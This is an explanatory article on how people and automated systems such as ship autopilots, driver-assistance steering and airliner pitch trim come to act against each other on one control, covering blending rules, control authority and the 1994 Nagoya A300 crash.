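# Shared control without mutual awareness: how people and automated systems come to work against each other on one control

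## What does it mean for a person and a machine to share one control?

Ships, aircraft and cars often let both a person at a wheel or stick and an automated system move the same rudder, tail surface or front wheels. Similarly, a software agent on a computer may change files or settings that a person is also working on. Usually the two cooperate or take turns without difficulty. But when both act at once and at least one lacks information that the other is acting, their commands can work against each other for some time before anyone notices.

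In a simple imagined case, a ship's autopilot is holding heading 030 (degrees clockwise from north), and the wheel still works while the autopilot is on. The helmsman turns the wheel to starboard (right) to pass a buoy. The bow swings right, and the autopilot orders the rudder left to bring it back. The rudder is the effector, the thing that acts on the world and that both parties can move. Each party sends it a command, in this case an angle.

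The autopilot works by a feedback loop. A compass measures the heading, the autopilot subtracts that measurement from the heading set on its dial, and the difference (the error) determines the rudder command. The rudder turns the ship, the compass measures again, and the cycle repeats. In its simplest form:

rudder command = K × (set heading − measured heading)

K is a fixed number called the gain, and a positive result means rudder to starboard. With K at 1, a ship that has swung from 030 to 040 has an error of −10, and the autopilot orders ten degrees of rudder to port, or left. Real autopilots add other terms, such as one that damps the rate of turn. The set heading is the machine's goal, in the limited sense that the loop drives the measurement towards it.

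The helmsman closes a second control loop through the same rudder. He watches the bow against the buoy and adjusts the wheel until the view is right. Each party's effort enters the other's loop as a disturbance. The autopilot makes the same correction for a ten-degree swing whether a gust, a current or the helmsman caused it. The helmsman, in turn, may attribute the ship's sluggishness to the current.

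A party's control authority is the extent to which its commands can determine what the effector does. Authority can be full, partial or nil, and a person cannot judge it from the position of his own hands. The Nautical Institute's *Aground, Approaches to Melbourne, Australia* describes a ship that began to swing too fast to starboard after a two-degree adjustment to the autopilot. An apprentice put the override tiller to port five and then port ten, and cancelled the override alarm while doing so. When the master leaned past him to order hard to port, the rudder indicator showed starboard 15. The swing slowed and stopped only after the master switched from autopilot to manual steering and a crew member put the wheel hard to port.

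Authority usually depends on the mode, the state of an automated system that determines what it controls and how it responds to input. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine Investigation Report M14C0045* describes three steering modes of a typical cargo ship. In follow-up mode, the helmsman sets an angle with the wheel, and the rudder moves to that angle and stays there. In non-follow-up mode, he holds a small tiller to one side, and the rudder keeps moving until he lets go. In autopilot mode, he enters a course and the machine controls the rudder. The same hand movement can therefore have different results, or none. Psychologists use the term "mode error" for an action that suits one mode but is made in another.

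### Sharing and trading

The standard vocabulary comes from work on underwater robots that an operator controls from a distance with a computer's help. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) say that person and computer share control when they are "working on the same task at the same time", and trade control when they work on it at different times (quoted in de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022, *Shared control versus traded control in driving*).

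One vehicle can combine shared and traded control. In an example from de Winter and colleagues, a driver shares the steering with a system that applies guiding torque to the wheel, but has traded control of the speed to adaptive cruise control, which maintains the distance to the car ahead. The automation can also initiate a trade, as when an emergency braking system takes control of the brakes because a crash is close.

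Forty years after the first definition, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, found little agreement on what the term covered and proposed a stricter definition. Under it, people and robots in shared control "are interacting congruently in a perception-action cycle" to perform a changing task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. "Congruently" refers at least to time, since they use it to exclude traded control. They also exclude warning systems, which support perception but leave the action to the person, and stability systems that do what no human could do unaided. For example, a computer that keeps an inherently unstable aircraft in the air does not share the pilot's task, because the pilot could never have performed it. An automatic function that adjusts a tail surface the pilot can also adjust by hand seems to meet the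 requirement that a person could do the task alone.

Abbink and colleagues add a design rule that each party should directly perceive how the other is shaping its intent, without waiting to see the result in the vehicle's motion. This is a standard for good shared control, and the systems involved in most of the accidents that matter here did not meet it. The 1978 wording is more useful for studying those accidents because it requires only that both parties work on the same task at the same time, so it also covers arrangements that nobody intended.

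### When a handover fails

Most autopilots are designed for traded control, in which the person and the machine take turns. When the machine hands over to the person, the person's commands must start to take effect and the machine's must stop. If the person starts and the machine doesn't stop, both are active at once. The system also lacks the features that a designer of shared control would have included, such as a wheel that transmits each one's force to the other.

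The New Zealand ferry *Aratere* ran aground after a failure of this sort in June 2024. According to the Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Maritime inquiry MO-2024-204* (2026), the ship had left Picton with 48 people on board and a steering control system that had been in service for three weeks. The crew could steer from any of several consoles by transferring control to it. A master who was refamiliarising himself with the ship pressed the autopilot's "execute" button, expecting a 3° turn to starboard. The ship had already passed the point for that turn, and the autopilot had locked on to the next turn, of 34°.

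Thirty-one seconds later the master in command saw on the electronic chart that the ship was leaving its track, and ordered hand steering with the rudder hard to port. The helmsperson pressed the takeover button and turned the wheel. The autopilot kept control of the rudders, and the ship kept turning to starboard. The new system transferred control only if the rudder commands at the two consoles were within 2° of each other, or if someone held down the button at the central wheel for five seconds. Nobody had trained the crew on either feature.

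An alignment rule is usually reasonable because it keeps the rudder from jumping at the moment of transfer. But a person who takes over in an emergency does so because the machine's command is wrong, so the two commands are likely to be far more than 2° apart. Every further degree of port wheel took the helmsperson further from meeting the condition.

The master then put both engines full astern, and the officer of the watch started the bow thrusters, propellers that push the bow sideways. Someone also engaged two small tillers connected directly to the steering gear, which did move the rudders to port. The ship was aground less than two minutes after the master noticed the turn. Abbink and colleagues regard trading control as the better choice when the person has enough time to re-engage with the task and respond. On the *Aratere*, that time ran out before the crew could work out why the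 button had not worked.

The crew and the autopilot shared the ship during this struggle, though arguably not the wheel, which had no authority over the rudders. For part of that time, the autopilot was turning the ship through the rudders while the crew was trying to stop it through the propellers. Cases in which the parties move different effectors with one combined effect belong to the same problem. The best-known example is the tail of an airliner, where the pilot's column moves one surface, an automatic system can move another, and both raise or lower the nose.

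A person and a machine can work against each other when the effects of their commands overlap. *Shared and Traded Telerobotic Visual Control* applies the word "shared" to a camera-carrying robot arm on which the operator and an automatic tracking system command motion along separate, perpendicular directions. These commands need not oppose each other, as long as motion in one direction doesn't affect motion in the other. The effects of rudders and propellers can't be separated in this way.

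### Who knows that the other is acting

Mutual awareness exists when each party has correct, current information that the other is acting and about what it is trying to do. A machine counts as aware of a person's action if it measures the person's input and its software represents that input as something the person is doing, separate from wind, load or sensor noise. An autopilot that measures only the heading is not aware of the helmsman, however strongly it reacts to his steering.

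The person and the machine may each detect the other or not, which gives four combinations, and all of them occur in ordinary life. With some lane-keeping systems, each detects the other. The driver feels the motor push the steering wheel, and the system measures the torque she applies with her hands. When both apply force to the same physical control, researchers call it haptic shared control. Only the person detects the other when a driver with basic cruise control set to 100 km/h presses the accelerator to overtake. He knows the cruise control is on, but it measures only road speed, so it registers 110 as an error and reduces its throttle command while he increases his.

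Sometimes only the machine detects that the control is shared. For example, a phone may adjust its screen brightness automatically and record each movement of the slider as the owner's correction. An owner who has never heard of this function brightens the screen, finds it dim an hour later and brightens it again. Finally, suppose an office worker who feels cold puts an electric heater under her desk, close to the sensor that governs the building's radiators. The sensor warms up and the controller cuts the radiators. The room gets colder and she turns the heater up, a cycle that can continue all winter. She does not know that the controller is responding to her heater, and the controller has no representation of her or the heater.

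The combinations differ in who can end a conflict. The overtaking driver can switch off the cruise control. The phone could display a message if its designers had provided one. In the office, someone has to work out the cause from its effects.

The person and the machine can also know more or less about what the other is doing. *Shared resource control between human and computer* describes a planning program that monitors what a person does with a manipulator that both can use. The program detects when the person's action changes the state of the world it had assumed, and it alerts the person if an action would undo a goal it has already achieved or put another out of reach. A torque reading provides much less information, because it doesn't relate the person's input to the machine's goals.

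The *Aratere* is an intermediate case. Mutual awareness includes knowing both that the other is steering and what it is steering towards. The bridge team knew that the autopilot was steering, but for half a minute they were wrong about what it was steering towards. The steering control system compared the wheel's command with the autopilot's, so it measured the helmsperson's input. By design, that comparison determined whether control could be transferred, and a large difference counted against the person trying to take over.

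### Conflict, disagreement and failure

Two parties can have different goals without being in conflict. Suppose the helmsman is steering for a lighthouse and the autopilot for heading 040. While the lighthouse bears 040 from the ship, the same rudder angle serves both. If a current then pushes the ship sideways and the bearing changes to 050, no single rudder angle serves both, and the two are in conflict. Conflict here means that the commands or goals are incompatible, whether or not either party is aware of it. Two parties with the same goal can also conflict, because they may issue incompatible commands if they measure the situation differently.

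Conflict also differs from component failure, in which a part no longer does what its specification requires. On the *Aratere*, the autopilot carried out the next turn in its program, and the transfer rule blocked a transfer that did not meet its conditions. When the crew tested the five-second press afterwards, it worked for the central wheel, where the helmsperson had tried to take over, but did not work as expected for the consoles on the bridge wings.

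The grounding of the tanker *Halit Bey* in the St. Lawrence River in April 2014 shows how easily people can mistake an override for a steering failure. No autopilot was steering at the time, so the problem was which control had authority, not a contest between two active parties. A helmsman was steering by the wheel when an alarm sounded, the ship veered to port, and the wheel stopped having any effect. Officers tried the tiller on the right-hand control panel and switched between modes there, without result, and one of the pilots reported that the ship had lost its steering. The alarm was for the autopilot override. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that a light touch on a small unlabelled joystick on the other panel could trigger this override in any of the three modes, and that it disabled every other means of steering on the bridge until someone pressed a reset button.

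A technician who came aboard that evening could not reproduce the fault and reported that the steering "did work normally". He added a reminder that the centre joystick disables all other controls. The investigators also tested a similar tanker, the *Manas*, which had a steering control system from the same manufacturer but only one selector panel. On the *Manas*, touching the stick in autopilot mode switched the autopilot off and left the crew steering with that stick. The *Halit Bey* had two panels from different manufacturers, and the posters on its bridge explained only one of them.

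## How do two commands become one movement?

The steering systems of the *Halit Bey* and the *Manas* had different rules for turning several possible commands into one rudder angle. Wherever two parties can move the same mechanism, there is such a rule, even if nobody designed it. The rule determines whose command counts when the commands differ, and it limits what each party can learn about the other from the resulting movement.

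### Adding forces

The simplest rule is a physical one. If a driver and an electric motor both turn the same steering column, their torques (turning forces) add up, along with the torque that the road exerts through the tyres. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, write the motion of a jointly steered car in a standard form from control engineering. With u_h for the person's input and u_a for the automated system's, it reads:

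dx/dt = A·x + B·(u_h + u_a) + B_w·w

The state x includes the car's heading and its position in the lane, and dx/dt is the rate at which the state changes. A describes how the car moves by itself, B describes how strongly it responds to steering, and the last term covers disturbances such as wind. The two inputs enter only as a sum, so the car moves the same way whether a driver alone applies 3 units to the left or a driver applies 8 to the left against a motor applying 5 to the right.

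The driver gets better information from the steering wheel than from the car's motion because she feels the motor's torque in her hands, provided that she is holding the wheel and can tell that torque from the road's. The machine needs a torque sensor, and software that uses it, to get equivalent information about her. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) points out that controllers that regulate only the steering angle treat the driver's torque as a perturbation. They respond to her effort without representing it as hers, as the ship's autopilot did with the helmsman's.

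On a shared shaft, each party's authority depends on how stiffly it holds its position. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, built a driving simulator whose motor applied torque in proportion to the gap between the wheel's angle and the angle the automation called for. They compared a gain of 5.96 newton metres per radian with one of 18.46. If a driver holds the wheel 30 degrees away from the automation's angle, the motor applies about 3 newton metres at the lower gain and nearly 10 at the higher. She can resist by tensing her arms or give way by relaxing them, so the division of authority changes from moment to moment.

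### Blending

Software can combine commands before they reach the effector. In linear blending, it forms a weighted average:

u = a·u_h + (1 − a)·u_a

The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and belongs to the person. At 1 the person has full control, and at 0 the machine has. (Some papers attach the symbol to the machine's command instead.)

Designers set the weight in many ways. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) describes a robot with a fixed weight of 0.5, chosen heuristically. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), the machine's share rises with its confidence about what the person is trying to do, up to a ceiling of 0.8, so that the person always keeps some influence. In *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015), people control robots through a brain-computer interface, and the person's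 weight goes up when the two commands differ widely, so that the person can break away from the assistance. By contrast, the rule on the *Aratere* kept the helmsperson from taking over when the difference was large.

Blending can work well. Marcano and colleagues report that in obstacle-avoidance tests with a remotely driven vehicle, a blending controller cut collisions by 78% compared with manual driving, while speed rose by 26%. But blending can leave the operator with little idea of what the machine is doing. Suppose an operator commands a turn of 10 degrees to the right and the vehicle steers 4 degrees to the right. The operator's command may have a weight of 0.4 while the machine commands no turn, or a weight of 0.7 while the machine commands 10 degrees to the left. The operator knows his own command and can see the result, but he can't work out the machine's command without knowing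 the weight.

The blending software receives the person's command as a number. Even if that number is exact, the part of the system that plans the machine's command may not use it and may plan as if nobody else were steering. Trautman (2015) observes in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* that in linear blending, the planner works out its best command independently of the operator, and the two commands are averaged afterwards.

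### Coupled and uncoupled control

In what Marcano and colleagues call coupled shared control, a mechanical linkage connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. The driver and the motor turn the same mechanism, and the driver can override the motor by applying enough force. In uncoupled shared control, as in steer-by-wire cars, a computer reads the angle of the steering wheel and sends its own command to the road wheels. The automation has final authority because the driver's command has to pass through it. Wang and colleagues call these two types "direct" and "indirect".

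The blending formula applies literally only to uncoupled steering, where software can scale the driver's angle before using it, whereas nothing scales the driver's torque on a coupled column.

The linkage also affects what the driver can learn from the steering wheel. In a coupled car, the wheel's position corresponds to that of the road wheels, and part of the force on it comes from the machine. In an uncoupled car, one controller steers while another generates the feel of the wheel through a separate motor. If that second controller imitates only the resistance of the road, the wheel can feel normal while the car steers at a different angle from the driver's. The designer therefore has to add feedback about what the automation is trying to do, which Marcano and colleagues consider necessary in every uncoupled system. They say the main drawback of coupled steering is that driver and machine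 apply opposing torques when their intentions differ. Uncoupled steering reduces this conflict, but drivers may feel a lack of control and have to get used to a car that can turn further than they asked.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the choice in an emergency. Their 48 drivers travelled at a constant 60 km/h, and occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle moved into the lane about a second ahead. The automation then steered left around it. For one group of 16, the experimenters decoupled the wheel during the manoeuvre, so drivers felt the motor's torque but could not influence the car. The other two groups had coupled wheels, one with the low-gain motor and one with the high-gain one.

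Each group met 128 obstacles at which the automation worked as intended. The decoupled group hit none of them, the high-gain group six and the low-gain group 29. Each driver's last trial then contained a fault they had not been warned about. For half of the drivers, the automation swerved towards oncoming traffic although there was nothing to avoid. The stiffness of the high-gain motor, which had kept drivers from spoiling correct manoeuvres, now made it hard for them to stop a wrong one. Seven of the eight drivers with that motor had a collision in this condition, as did all eight decoupled drivers, compared with three of the eight with the low-gain motor.

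For the other half, the automation failed to react to a real obstacle. Six of eight decoupled drivers hit it, compared with four with high gain and two with low gain. With so few drivers, the difference could be due to chance.

The decoupled drivers in the false swerve could feel the motor turning the wheel but lacked the authority to do anything about it. These were small groups of people in their twenties in a stationary simulator, but Heesen, Dziennus and colleagues (2014), in *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance*, found a similar pattern with 45 participants in a real car on a test track. Temporary decoupling improved avoidance but left drivers less able to counteract a false manoeuvre, even though they could override the system by steering hard enough in the opposite direction.

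### Why two safe commands can cause a collision

Suppose a robot is rolling towards a pillar. The operator steers to pass one metre to the left of the pillar's centre, and the planner steers to pass one metre to the right. Either path alone is safe, but blending them with equal weights sends the robot straight into the pillar.

Changing the weight does not always prevent a collision. The blended path runs 1 − 2a metres to the right of the pillar's centre, so if the robot needs to stay at least half a metre from that centre, it collides for every weight between 0.25 and 0.75. Trautman's core objection to linear blending is that near-equal weights are dangerous, a large weight for the machine overrides a person whose choice was safe, and a large weight for the person effectively withdraws the assistance.

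Linearly blending two safe commands can produce an unsafe one when the set of safe commands is not convex. A set is convex if everything between any two of its members also belongs to it, which fails when an obstacle lies between two safe paths. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) repeats this objection to linear blending and notes that the method is still one of the most widely used. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out that some commands, such as "up" and "right", cannot be blended into another definite command at all, and instead blends the probabilities of choosing each one.

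One possible fix is a collision guard that ignores the person's command whenever the planner classes it as unsafe. The guard is only as good as the machine's information, though, and it may override a person who knows more. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, accepts that a guard would protect a car when a startled driver looks up from her phone and jerks the wheel. But he also describes a driver trying to merge into heavy traffic, who can tell from eye contact that another driver will let her in. The planner finds no gap it rates as safe enough, so the guard blocks her and the car stays where it is.

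Trautman's alternative is to postpone the choice of a single command. The system keeps several possible paths for the machine, and if necessary several for the person, and scores every combination:

score = agreement × probability of the person's path × probability of the machine's path

Agreement falls as the two paths move apart. In his formula it equals exp(−d²/2γ), where d is the distance between them and γ sets how much disagreement the system tolerates. The vehicle then follows the machine's path from the highest-scoring combination. The machine's probabilities also account for the obstacles, so a path through the pillar gets a probability close to zero.

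In the pillar example, suppose the planner gives the right-hand path a probability of 0.6 and the left-hand path 0.4, and the system takes the operator's command to go left at face value. With γ at 1, the left-hand path scores 0.4 and the right-hand path about 0.08. The robot goes left, although the planner gave the right-hand path a slightly higher probability. Trautman shows that linear blending is a special case of his method, in which the models of the person and the machine each contain only one likely path.

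The method still requires judgement. With γ at 10, the right-hand path scores highest, at 0.49, so the system overrides the operator. Trautman argues that his approach avoids hand-chosen weights, but someone still has to choose γ, and that choice can determine whether the operator prevails, although the robot misses the pillar either way. A larger difficulty is obtaining the probabilities. Trautman concedes that the full joint distribution of what the person, the machine and the surroundings will do is not known in advance, so designers must approximate it. Like any other method, this one cannot account for an obstacle that the planner has failed to detect. His 2015 paper was theoretical and included no experiments.

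In *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues later compared linear blending with a practical version of the probabilistic method in a wheelchair simulator. They analysed data from ten able-bodied participants, who drove through narrow corridors using a joystick, switches in a headrest, and a sip-and-puff switch, which is operated by breath. With the sip-and-puff switch, participants averaged 29 collisions without assistance, 9.4 with linear blending and 5.4 with the probabilistic method. With the headrest, the corresponding averages were 8.6, 1.3 and 2.2, so linear blending did slightly better. Neither form of assistance made a significant difference with the joystick. The researchers judged the two methods similar overall. *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017) reports a clearer safety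 advantage for the probabilistic method, particularly among novices.

Although the geometric objection still applies, these trials suggest that careful weighting can avoid much of the problem in practice. The linear controller in the simulator gave the planner a very high share of control near obstacles, where averaging the two commands would have done the most harm.

### Selection and overwriting

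Selection uses one party's command and discards the other's. It is the extreme case of blending, with the weight at 1 or 0, so the result is never a compromise between the two commands. Either party can trigger a switch in control. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2019) compared a scheme in which the driver took over by pressing a button with one in which the automation took over when it predicted a collision.

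Under selection, the discarded command produces no force or movement, so a conflict may leave no physical trace for the party whose command is in use. The other party may notice only that the vehicle fails to respond, as the helmsperson on the *Aratere* did, and needs a light or a message to learn why. When the selection changes, the effector can jump from one command to the other, which the *Aratere*'s two-degree rule was meant to prevent.

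Many devices follow a simpler rule, under which the last command wins. A thermostat or a screen-brightness control stores one value, and each new command overwrites it. How long a command lasts then depends on when the next one arrives. If a program rewrites a setting ten times a second, a person's change lasts a tenth of a second at most. If the program runs only at midnight, the change lasts until then. The stored value usually carries no record of who set it, so the person sees only that it has changed back. A program that writes without first reading the old value does not detect that it is undoing a change. People and software agents that edit the same file can overwrite each other's work the same way.

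### Two effectors with one combined effect

The two parties may also move separate effectors whose effects add up. At the tail of most airliners, the pilot's column moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the horizontal stabiliser. An automatic system can tilt the stabiliser itself. Both change the aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose. A simple model gives each input its own strength:

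rate of pitch change = b_h·u_h + b_a·u_a

If a degree of stabiliser has twice the effect of a degree of elevator, the pilot needs two degrees of elevator to cancel each degree of stabiliser. Once the elevator reaches the end of its travel, the pilot cannot cancel any more stabiliser movement with the column.

Neither party's control shows what the other is doing. The column's position reflects the elevator, while the stabiliser has a separate indicator. The aircraft's motion shows only the combined effect, so two large opposing inputs that balance can look like calm flight. An automatic system that measures the motion but not the column also detects only the combined effect. This arrangement contributed to the crash at Nagoya in 1994 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

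### An illustration: holding against a machine that keeps adjusting

An invented example with one number, x, shows how such a balance can arise. It could stand for a heading or a pitch angle. Both parties' inputs change it directly:

dx/dt = u_h + u_a

This is the equation for a jointly steered car reduced to its simplest form, without disturbances or any motion of the vehicle's own. The person wants x to be 0 and the machine's target is 10. Suppose first that each corrects in proportion to the error, with a gain of 2:

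u_h = 2·(0 − x)
u_a = 2·(10 − x)

The sum is 20 − 4x, which reaches zero at x = 5. There the person pushes down with 10 units, the machine pushes up with 10, and nothing moves. Neither has reached its target, and someone who saw only x couldn't tell that both were pushing. Because the gains are equal, x settles midway between the two targets, so adding forces can also steer a vehicle into the pillar. If the person triples his gain to 6, x settles at 2.5. Pushing harder brings x closer to his target of 0, but never all the way there.

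Many automatic controllers do more than react to the present error. A controller that corrects only in proportion to the error stops short of its target under a constant load. If a steady wind pushes x down with 4 units and nobody else is acting, the machine above comes to rest at 8, because it needs an error of 2 to produce the 4 units that balance the wind. Engineers solve this by letting the controller accumulate error over time:

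u_a = k·∫(10 − x) dt

The integral is a running total, so when x is below 10, the machine's push keeps growing until x reaches 10. The constant k sets how fast it grows. The designer wants this behavior when the machine is pushing against wind.

The person now holds against this machine, with his gain back at 2 and k at 1. At the start, x is 0 and neither is pushing.

| Time | x | Person's push | Machine's push |
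|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.6 | 5.3 down | 9.0 up |
| 3 seconds | 8.0 | 16.0 down | 17.5 up |
| 5 seconds | 9.6 | 19.2 down | 19.5 up |
| Eventually | 10 | 20 down | 20 up |

x comes to rest at the machine's target, 10 units away from where the person wants it, and he ends up pushing with 20 units, twice as hard as before. A higher gain does not help him. At a gain of 4, x still settles at 10, and each party pushes with 40 units. The machine's accumulation is designed to cancel a steady push of any size, so it cancels his as it would a steady wind. If he too pushes harder the longer the error lasts, and both parties keep their proportional corrections, x stays at 5 while both pushes grow until one party reaches its limit.

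Letting go makes things worse. Suppose the person, who started with a gain of 2, releases the control once x has settled at 10. The machine has no error then, but its running total still commands 20 units, so x starts to move away at 20 units a second. The total shrinks only while x is above 10, and it takes about 1.6 seconds to reach zero. By then x has reached 30. x then swings back past the target to −10 and would keep swinging, because only the person's push was damping the motion. Real controllers usually include damping and limits on the running total, which make the swing smaller.

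A slower machine can cause a larger swing when the person lets go. With k at 0.25, the opposing push builds up more gradually, so his effort seems to work for longer. The push still eventually reaches the same 20 units. When he lets go, x swings to 50 because the total takes longer to run down.

The same build-up can occur when a selector passes only one command at a time. If the person has sole control and holds x at 0 while the machine continues to add up its error, the machine's unused command grows by 10 units every second and takes effect when the system selects it again. Engineers call this windup and usually prevent it by stopping the accumulation while a command is out of use. This would not help the person in the earlier example, because the machine's command was in use the whole time.

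To end the contest, the person has to stop the accumulation and remove what has already built up. Switching the machine off may only stop the accumulation. If the machine's effector stays where it was, the 20 units remain, and the person must keep pushing just as hard until he finds the effector and moves it back.

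## How did pilots and automatic systems come to fight over an aircraft's pitch?

When an airline pilot pushes the control column forward, the elevator tilts down, the tail rises and the nose drops. Holding the elevator at an angle takes steady force, so the horizontal stabiliser in front of it can slowly tilt too, until the aircraft holds the wanted pitch with the elevator in line with the stabiliser and no load on the column. Pilots call this adjustment trim and make it with a thumb switch on the column or a wheel beside the thrust levers. An engaged autopilot makes it automatically. An aircraft is out of trim when the stabiliser is set wrongly for the flight path and someone has to keep pushing or pulling to compensate.

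### Nagoya, 26 April 1994

China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, was approaching Nagoya at night with 271 people on board. The first officer was flying by hand and the captain was monitoring him. At 20:14:05 local time, at about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, which sits below the knob of the thrust lever and selects go-around mode, used to abandon a landing and climb away. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not explain the slip, but noted in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) that fingers closing around the thrust lever move in the direction that triggers the go lever.

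The autopilots were off, so at first the new mode changed only the engine thrust and the guidance on the pilots' displays. The aircraft rose above the glide path, the radio beam that marks the descent to the runway. The first officer pushed the column and eased the thrust back, and the aircraft levelled off at 1,040 feet. Within five seconds the captain told him that he had triggered the go lever, and the first officer agreed he had touched it. The captain then told him to "disengage it", most likely meaning the mode. Both pilots therefore knew at this stage that the aircraft was in go-around mode.

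At 20:14:18 one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. Neither pilot announced it, and the commission could not establish who had done it. The commission suggested that the crew wanted to select landing mode and let the autopilots bring the aircraft back to the glide path. But pressing the landing-mode button could not cancel go-around mode. The crew first had to select different modes for both vertical and sideways guidance, and they never did. The autopilots engaged in go-around mode, which commands a climb, while the first officer was pushing the nose down towards the runway.

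The pilot's push was strong enough to mechanically disconnect the autopilot's actuator from the elevator, as the design allowed. But the autopilot stayed engaged and still controlled the stabiliser, which began to tilt nose-up two seconds later.

| Local time | Altitude | Stabiliser | Elevator | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | 1,070 ft | 5.3° nose-up | 0–1° nose-down | First officer triggers the go lever |
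| 20:14:18 | 1,040 ft | 5.3° nose-up | 3.5° nose-down | Both autopilots engage |
| 20:14:37 | 880 ft | 12.3° nose-up | 8.5° nose-down | Stabiliser reaches full nose-up |
| 20:14:57 | 570 ft | 12.3° nose-up | 9.9° nose-down | Engines go to high thrust automatically |

The stabiliser and its elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so moving the stabiliser by one degree had much more effect than moving the elevators by one degree. Even so, the first officer seemed to be succeeding for a while. He reduced thrust, which also lowers the nose on an aircraft with engines under its wings, and at about 20:14:26 the aircraft started down towards the glide path. Four seconds later the nose began to rise again, because the stabiliser's effect had kept growing while the push against it stayed steady, and it now exceeded the elevators' effect.

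The first officer could feel that the column was abnormally heavy, but he did not tell the captain. At 20:14:20, 20:14:34 and 20:14:39, the cockpit recorder picked up sounds that the commission took to be his trim switch. The switch had no effect because the autopilots were on. If he knew that the autopilots disabled the switch, his pressing it suggests that he did not know they were on, though he may have pressed it out of habit.

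The captain could not feel the column. He pointed out twice more, at 20:14:30 and 20:14:45, that the aircraft was in go-around mode, and he told the first officer to push. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission offered three explanations for that instruction. He may not have known that the autopilots were on, or he may have thought that the first officer had cancelled go-around mode. He may also have believed, from his experience on Boeing 747s, that a pilot could overpower an autopilot. The A300 let pilots help the autopilot capture the glide path by putting pressure on the column, which could have encouraged the same belief.

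At 20:14:49, at about 700 feet, the first officer announced that he had disengaged the autopilots. Disengaging them ended the conflict but left the stabiliser at its limit. Two seconds later he reported, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." A long press on the trim switch was needed and would now have worked, but the stabiliser did not move for another 22 seconds.

Meanwhile, the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, had passed 11.5°, and a second automatic function, the aircraft's stall protection, greatly increased thrust. Because the engines were below the wing, this pushed the nose up further. The captain took over at 20:15:03 and held the column fully forward, apparently still unaware of the stabiliser's position. "What's the matter with this?" he asked. At 20:15:11, with the nose already at 21.5°, he gave up the landing and applied full thrust. He trimmed only in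 short bursts. The nose reached 52.6° at 20:15:26, and the aircraft stalled near the top of its climb at 1,730 feet. It hit the ground beside the runway at 20:15:45, 100 seconds after the touch on the go lever. Of the people on board, 264 died.

### Three warnings and a modification

Airbus had already seen pilots and autopilots move the two tail surfaces in opposite directions. In March 1985, the autopilot of an A300-600 was holding 4,200 feet while the crew, who evidently thought it was off, pushed the column to continue their descent. The stabiliser went to full nose-up and the nose eventually rose to 24°. The crew recovered after a change of autopilot mode reversed the stabiliser's trim.

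Airbus then designed a change so that a force of more than 15 kilograms on the column would disconnect the autopilot. The French aviation authority approved the change in March 1988, but it did not apply in go-around mode or during the final part of an automatic landing. The next two incidents, on related Airbus types, both involved go-around mode.

At Helsinki in January 1989, the captain of an A300 accidentally triggered go-around mode, as the first officer at Nagoya later did. He pushed the column forward to avoid an abrupt pull-up for the passengers, and the stabiliser moved to 8° nose-up. The autopilot then disengaged, but both pilots thought it was still on. After they applied go-around thrust, the nose rose to 35.5° and the speed fell to 94 knots. They recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand.

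At Moscow on 11 February 1991, air traffic control told the crew of an A310 of the German airline Interflug to go around, so this time the crew selected go-around mode deliberately. The aircraft was light and climbed quickly, and the pilot pushed the column to reduce the climb. According to the German investigation, as summarised by the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the elevator reached 14° nose-down and the stabiliser 12° nose-up. At about 1,500 feet the autopilot changed automatically to the mode for levelling off at a chosen altitude. In that mode the pilot's continued push disconnected the autopilot, and the stabiliser stayed where it was.

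With high thrust and the stabiliser still nose-up, the aircraft pitched up to 88° and slowed to 30 knots. It stalled at 4,327 feet, fell to 1,487 feet and climbed steeply again. Each peak was higher than the last, until the aircraft reached 11,755 feet on its fourth climb. The crew still believed that the autopilot was engaged and did not recognise what the stabiliser was doing. They regained control after they reduced thrust and unintentionally operated the electric trim. Automatic disconnection would have helped more if it had come before the two surfaces had moved far apart.

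On 24 June 1993 Airbus issued a service bulletin, a notice to airlines about a modification, that extended the 15-kilogram rule to go-around mode above 400 feet. According to the aircraft's manual, overpowering the elevator actuator at Nagoya required a push of about 20 kilograms, so the first officer's push would have disconnected a modified autopilot. The commission concluded that the modification would have kept the aircraft from entering such a condition.

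China Airlines received the bulletin in July 1993. Airbus had classed it as "Recommended", with operational benefit or passenger comfort as the stated reason. The airline decided to modify each flight control computer when it next needed repair, but none was sent for repair in the ten months before the accident. After the accident, the Taiwanese authorities ordered prompt action, and the airline had modified all its aircraft of the type by 7 September 1994. The French authority made the change compulsory in August 1994.

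### Who was at fault at Nagoya

The commission attributed the accident to a combination of twelve factors involving the crew, the design and the handling of the earlier incidents. It criticised the pilots for engaging the autopilots in go-around mode and continuing the approach. The first officer kept pushing against strong resistance, the pilots coordinated poorly, and the captain took over late. In the commission's view, neither pilot properly understood the mode change or the effect of overpowering the autopilot.

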